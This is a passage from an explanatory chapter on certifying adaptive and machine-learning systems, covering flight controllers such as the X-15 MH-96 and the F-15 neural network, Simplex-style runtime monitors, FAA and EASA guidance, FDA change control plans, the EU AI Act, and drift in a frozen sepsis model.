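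Later researchers have tried to get such guarantees for the adaptation itself. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) analysed how the MH-96 and the aircraft might have become unstable together. They then described a controller based on Lyapunov's method, which proves stability by finding a quantity, similar to energy, that cannot grow as the system runs. Their design also allows for control surfaces reaching the end of their travel. The proof applies to the real aircraft only if the equations describe it accurately, and they can leave out faults that designers don't know about, such as the arcing in the X-15's probe motor.

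NASA used adaptive control cautiously in the Space Launch System, its large Moon rocket. The main controller has fixed gains chosen before flight. An adaptive part strengthens the controller's response when the rocket strays from its intended attitude and weakens that response on detecting unwanted oscillation. In 2013, NASA tested this software on an F/A-18 fighter that imitated the rocket's motion through more than 100 trajectories. The adaptive part does much less than the MH-96 did, so engineers can relate its behaviour to the fixed controller's ordinary safety margins.

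### A neural network in an F-15

Both of those controllers adjust only a few numbers. In the 2000s, NASA fitted a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that changed its weights in flight, hoping it would keep a damaged aircraft flyable.

The conventional part of the controller used a built-in model of the undamaged aircraft to calculate how to move the control surfaces. The network added corrections. Its update rule changed the weights according to the difference between the response the pilot should have got and the aircraft's actual response.

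In one set of tests, software froze one of the two horizontal tail surfaces. Normally, both move together to raise or lower the nose. With one frozen, pulling back on the stick moves only the other, so the nose rises too slowly and the aircraft also rolls. To restore normal handling, the network had to increase the working surface's movement and cancel the roll.

John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported the results in 2007. Pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, with the network's adaptation on and off. With adaptation on, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch but tended towards *pilot-induced oscillation* in roll, in which a pilot's corrections come slightly too late and keep the swing going. Pilots also adapt to the aircraft they fly, which makes it hard to predict how a learning controller and a person will behave together.

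This was useful research but weak evidence for putting such a network in an airliner. The failure was simulated, so the crew could end it by switching off the software. Real damage might also differ from anything the engineers simulated.

### Keeping a simple controller in reserve

Engineers can use a controller that nobody can fully verify if they install a much simpler backup beside it. A monitor watches the aircraft and hands control to the backup before the situation becomes dangerous, so engineers have to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between them. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a general design of this kind, called Simplex, in 2001.

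Suppose a learning controller flies a drone that must stay above 100 metres. The drone is descending at 20 metres a second, and the backup can slow the descent by 5 metres per second every second. It needs

20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop the descent. If the switch takes half a second, the drone falls another 10 metres first. So the monitor must hand over at 150 metres or higher, whatever the learning controller is doing and however it came to do it.

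The weak point is the figure of 5. If ice on the propellers halves the backup's braking power, it needs 80 metres instead of 40. A handover at 150 metres would then bring the drone down to 60 metres, well below the limit, even though the monitor and the backup worked as designed.

This is a serious problem for the F-15, because its network was meant for an aircraft so badly damaged that the conventional controller's model no longer fitted it. A backup verified on the undamaged aircraft may be useless in that situation.

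The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists monitors of this kind as a research topic in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The FAA asks whether the model behind the monitor is right, how confident anyone can be that the backup is safe, and why a backup that guarantees safe performance is not the main system. The drone's backup is not the main system because it can only stop the descent and can't deliver a parcel. If a backup can do the whole job safely, there is little reason to include the learning controller.

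A monitor might have helped Adams, because he had to remember to disengage the MH-96 himself while under an extremely high workload. An automatic switch could have disengaged it once the tail surfaces began to swing from limit to limit. But the switch would have needed its own power supply and sensors, since the electrical fault had already affected the computer that supplied his instruments.

### Why training breaks the chain of requirements

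The FAA distinguishes *learned AI*, which is fixed in operation, from *learning AI*, which changes in operation. Cursor's Composer is learned AI under this distinction, despite its frequent updates, and the MH-96 is learning AI.

Even learned AI is hard to fit into aviation's usual way of working, in which engineers begin with what the aircraft must do and derive requirements for each system, then for each piece of software. For example, an aircraft might be required to warn a pilot who is not lined up with the runway. For a landing aid that finds the runway in camera images, engineers could derive from this a requirement to locate the runway's edges to within one degree, and from that a function that looks for long straight lines. An inspector can then ask which requirement each function serves, and whether the functions together meet every requirement.

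Training breaks this chain of requirements. A neural network might locate the runway's edges well, but its designer didn't derive a weight of 0.37 from the requirement above it, and can't show by reasoning that all the weights together satisfy that requirement. The FAA describes the learned algorithm itself as the lowest-level requirements.

Engineers can still use conventional methods to check that a chip multiplies and adds the network's numbers correctly. This check shows that the aircraft contains the network its developers trained, but not that the network does what it should.

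The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they specify results: a system must do its intended job, and its failures must not create unacceptable danger. It accepts that the methods for showing this need to change. One approach it is exploring with NASA asks for evidence of three properties:

- *Intent*: the specified behaviour is what people actually need.
- *Correctness*: the system behaves as specified.
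- *Innocuity*: anything else the system does is harmless.

The FAA considers innocuity the hardest property to show for AI. Innocuity means that any part of a system not needed for its intended behaviour has no unacceptable effect. Faults like the Go program KataGo's weakness against large rings of stones are easy to miss.

Testing can replace only some of the missing reasoning. For a failure that could destroy an airliner, the usual target is less than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of flying. For a target of one failure in 1,000 hours, 3,000 hours would be enough. This is a good argument for the FAA's policy of starting with functions whose failure would matter little and moving to more critical ones as experience grows.

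### Why learning AI needs a different kind of approval

With learned AI, everyone knows which version they are assessing, because the developer can train it, freeze it, test it and submit the evidence. Once it is in service, the developer may collect data and train a better version, but that version also has to pass assessment before it can fly. The FAA notes that this limits how often developers can release updates. A five-hour cycle like Cursor's would leave almost no time for such an assessment.

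A learning system has too many possible versions to assess one by one. A controller with three gains, each with 10 possible values, has 1,000 combinations, and engineers could test all of them. A small network with 1,000 weights, each also limited to 10 values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

Even testing every combination would not be enough, because a controller can be stable at each fixed setting but unstable when the settings change quickly. Engineers would also have to know how the system changes from one version to the next. The FAA therefore concludes that safety assurance for learning AI must address the learning itself, or be part of the environment in which the system operates. A developer would need evidence that the update rule will keep the system within safe limits, whatever data it receives. The methods for restricting changes to language models' weights serve a similar purpose.

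The FAA says learning AI might need rules such as continuous monitoring and repeated certification, but it has made this a lower priority. It thinks methods for highly critical learned AI might be ready in three to five years, but expects work on learning AI to stay at the discovery stage for more than three years. On its *Technical Discipline* page, also from 2024, the FAA says traditional design assurance is not enough for systems that use machine learning to keep improving in operation.

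ACAS X, a newer standard for the equipment that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision, already uses weighted risk models developed through machine learning. Its predecessor used rules that people designed around particular scenarios. The learned behaviour of ACAS X doesn't change during a flight.

### Europe's aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been cautious about systems that learn in operation since its first AI roadmap in 2020, when it judged real-time learning incompatible with existing certification processes.

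EASA's more detailed guidance, Issue 02 from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. It sets objectives for the data, the training process and the finished model, but it isn't definitive. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed Issue 03, with comments open until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, AI that works with explicit rules and symbols, and advanced automation that may operate with no person present.

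Reinforcement learning, which EASA adds in Issue 03, is a training method, and developers can freeze the trained model as they can with any other method. AlphaZero, for example, learned by reinforcement, but a saved copy plays with fixed weights. Adding reinforcement learning therefore does not imply that EASA is about to accept aircraft that learn in flight, and EASA did not mention learning in operation when it announced Issue 03.

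In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect falling performance and *data drift* (a change in the data a system receives) after deployment. It also lists model updates among the factors that can affect a system's behaviour. These questions make sense for a frozen model that people monitor and replace, and they would be just as necessary for one that changed by itself.

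### Approving changes to a medical device in advance

People often have more time to check the output of medical software than that of a flight controller, and hospitals differ in their patients and equipment, so there is more to gain from changing a program after release. In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made a distinction similar to the FAA's. A *locked* algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input, while an *adaptive* one changes its behaviour through a defined learning process.

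A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised device normally has to apply to the FDA again. This is awkward for machine learning, since developers expect to retrain a model when they have more data. The FDA's solution is the *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Congress gave the plans a clear legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

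A plan has three parts. The example here is an invented program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays:

| Part | What it has to contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain the model on images from two more makes of scanner |
| Modification protocol | The data, training methods, tests, pass marks and release procedure | On 1,000 new images, find at least 92 per cent of collapsed lungs, with false alarms on no more than 5 per cent of healthy ones |
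| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will control the risks | The new version may do worse on old scanners, so test it on those too |

The FDA therefore approves a range of future models and a procedure for choosing among them, without knowing their weights. The plan can't give general permission to improve the product. If the manufacturer wants the program to look for lung cancer as well, it needs to submit a new application, because that changes what the device is for.

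The pass marks also need protection against luck. Suppose a retrained model is slightly too weak and has a 5 per cent chance of passing anyway. If the manufacturer trains 20 models like this and tests them all, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

(This assumes that the tests are independent.) A good protocol therefore limits the number of attempts or requires fresh test data.

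An early device with such a plan was Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. It helps people take ultrasound pictures of the heart, a skill that specialists normally take a long time to learn. The software estimates the quality of the live picture and gives the user instructions for moving the probe to improve it. In one study, eight nurses with no previous ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients. Heart specialists judged the pictures good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in 98.8 per cent of patients, and the size of the right ventricle in 92.5 per cent.

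The network that gives this advice learned its behaviour from ultrasound images, and each released version is fixed. The manufacturer's plan allowed for later improvements to the software. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires the manufacturer to state how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and which measures and pass marks it will use to test smaller changes. The nurses' results are good evidence for the version they used. The same procedure applies to later versions, so each needs its own test results.

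By mid-2025, the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had passed 1,200 entries, most of them in radiology. Counts like this show that regulators readily accept behaviour learned from data. They are much weaker evidence that regulators accept learning in operation, because a device can be on the list without ever changing after release.

The FDA's guidance allows software to install its own updates, and it also allows versions adapted to a particular hospital, but each update must stay within the plan and pass the plan's tests. In practice, an adaptive device is therefore a series of locked devices, with the steps between them fixed in advance.

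### Feedback loops and planned changes in the EU's AI Act

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, which covers many industries, defines AI systems to include both those that stay fixed in use and those that adapt. The Act's stricter provisions apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements, or a change in the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes do not count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A hospital program could therefore adapt to local patients without a new assessment each time, as long as the provider had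 specified how far it could change and had this assessed at the start.

When a system keeps learning, its outputs can influence the data it learns from later, which the Act calls a *feedback loop*. Article 15 requires developers to remove or reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort later inputs in this way.

Suppose a program warns doctors about patients who may develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of symptoms, 40 would develop sepsis without early treatment. The program gives a warning whenever it puts the risk above 20 per cent, so doctors treat all 100 early, and only 10 develop it. If the program then learns from these patients' records, it will put the risk at 10 per cent and stop giving warnings for them. Doctors will no longer treat such patients early, and 40 in 100 will develop sepsis again.

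The error in this example comes from using treated patients' outcomes to estimate the risk for untreated patients. Every record is accurate, and the update rule works as designed. A before-and-after test on recent records would not catch the error, because the new estimate fits those records better than the old one. The developers would have to record which patients were treated because of a warning, and account for that in the update.

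The EU AI Act applies to aviation indirectly, through changes to aviation law. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the section of the Act that contains Article 15.

### The cost of freezing

The main objection to these rules is that a model with frozen weights can become less safe as patients, diseases and equipment change. Valiant's guarantee assumed that examples come from a stable source, and hospital data rarely stay stable for long.

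Covid-19 produced an abrupt case. Many US hospitals used a sepsis warning model from Epic Systems, a maker of medical records software. Andrew Wong and colleagues counted its alerts at 24 hospitals in the weeks before and after the first Covid cases in 2020. The daily number of alerts rose by 43 per cent, although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. The number of alerts per patient therefore rose by a factor of

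1.43 ÷ 0.65 = 2.2

The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of the false alerts.

Some of the extra alerts were probably justified, because the patients who still came to hospital were sicker on average and severe Covid can cause sepsis. The alert counts alone therefore don't show how much worse the model had become. But a nurse who gets more than twice as many alerts per patient has less time to check each one. The episode is evidence of drift in a frozen model, but not of a failure in the FDA's rules, because this model had not gone through FDA authorisation.

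If the model had kept learning in the spring of 2020, it might have adapted well, or it might have learned patterns that were wrong again by the summer. It would have had only a few weeks of data, from unusual patients, while doctors were changing their treatments and often didn't yet know how each case would end. The feedback loop in the sepsis example would have been a further risk.

Regulators' approach to drift is to keep the model fixed, monitor its results, and replace it when they deteriorate. The FAA requires developers to consider all the conditions a system will meet in its lifetime, and handles any departure from them through the aircraft's continuing safety programme. EASA asks for a way to detect drift, and the FDA's change plans can make replacing the model quicker.

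This answer is reasonable, but delays in updating a model can still lead to missed cases. Suppose a hospital sees 100 patients with sepsis a month, and drift reduces the share that its model catches from 80 to 60 per cent. The model then misses 20 more cases every month. If it takes six months to notice the change, collect data, retrain the model and test it, the model will miss 120 extra cases. An approved plan that cuts the delay to two months would reduce that to 40. A system that learned continuously might miss fewer still, but its developers would have to show that it would not learn something worse.
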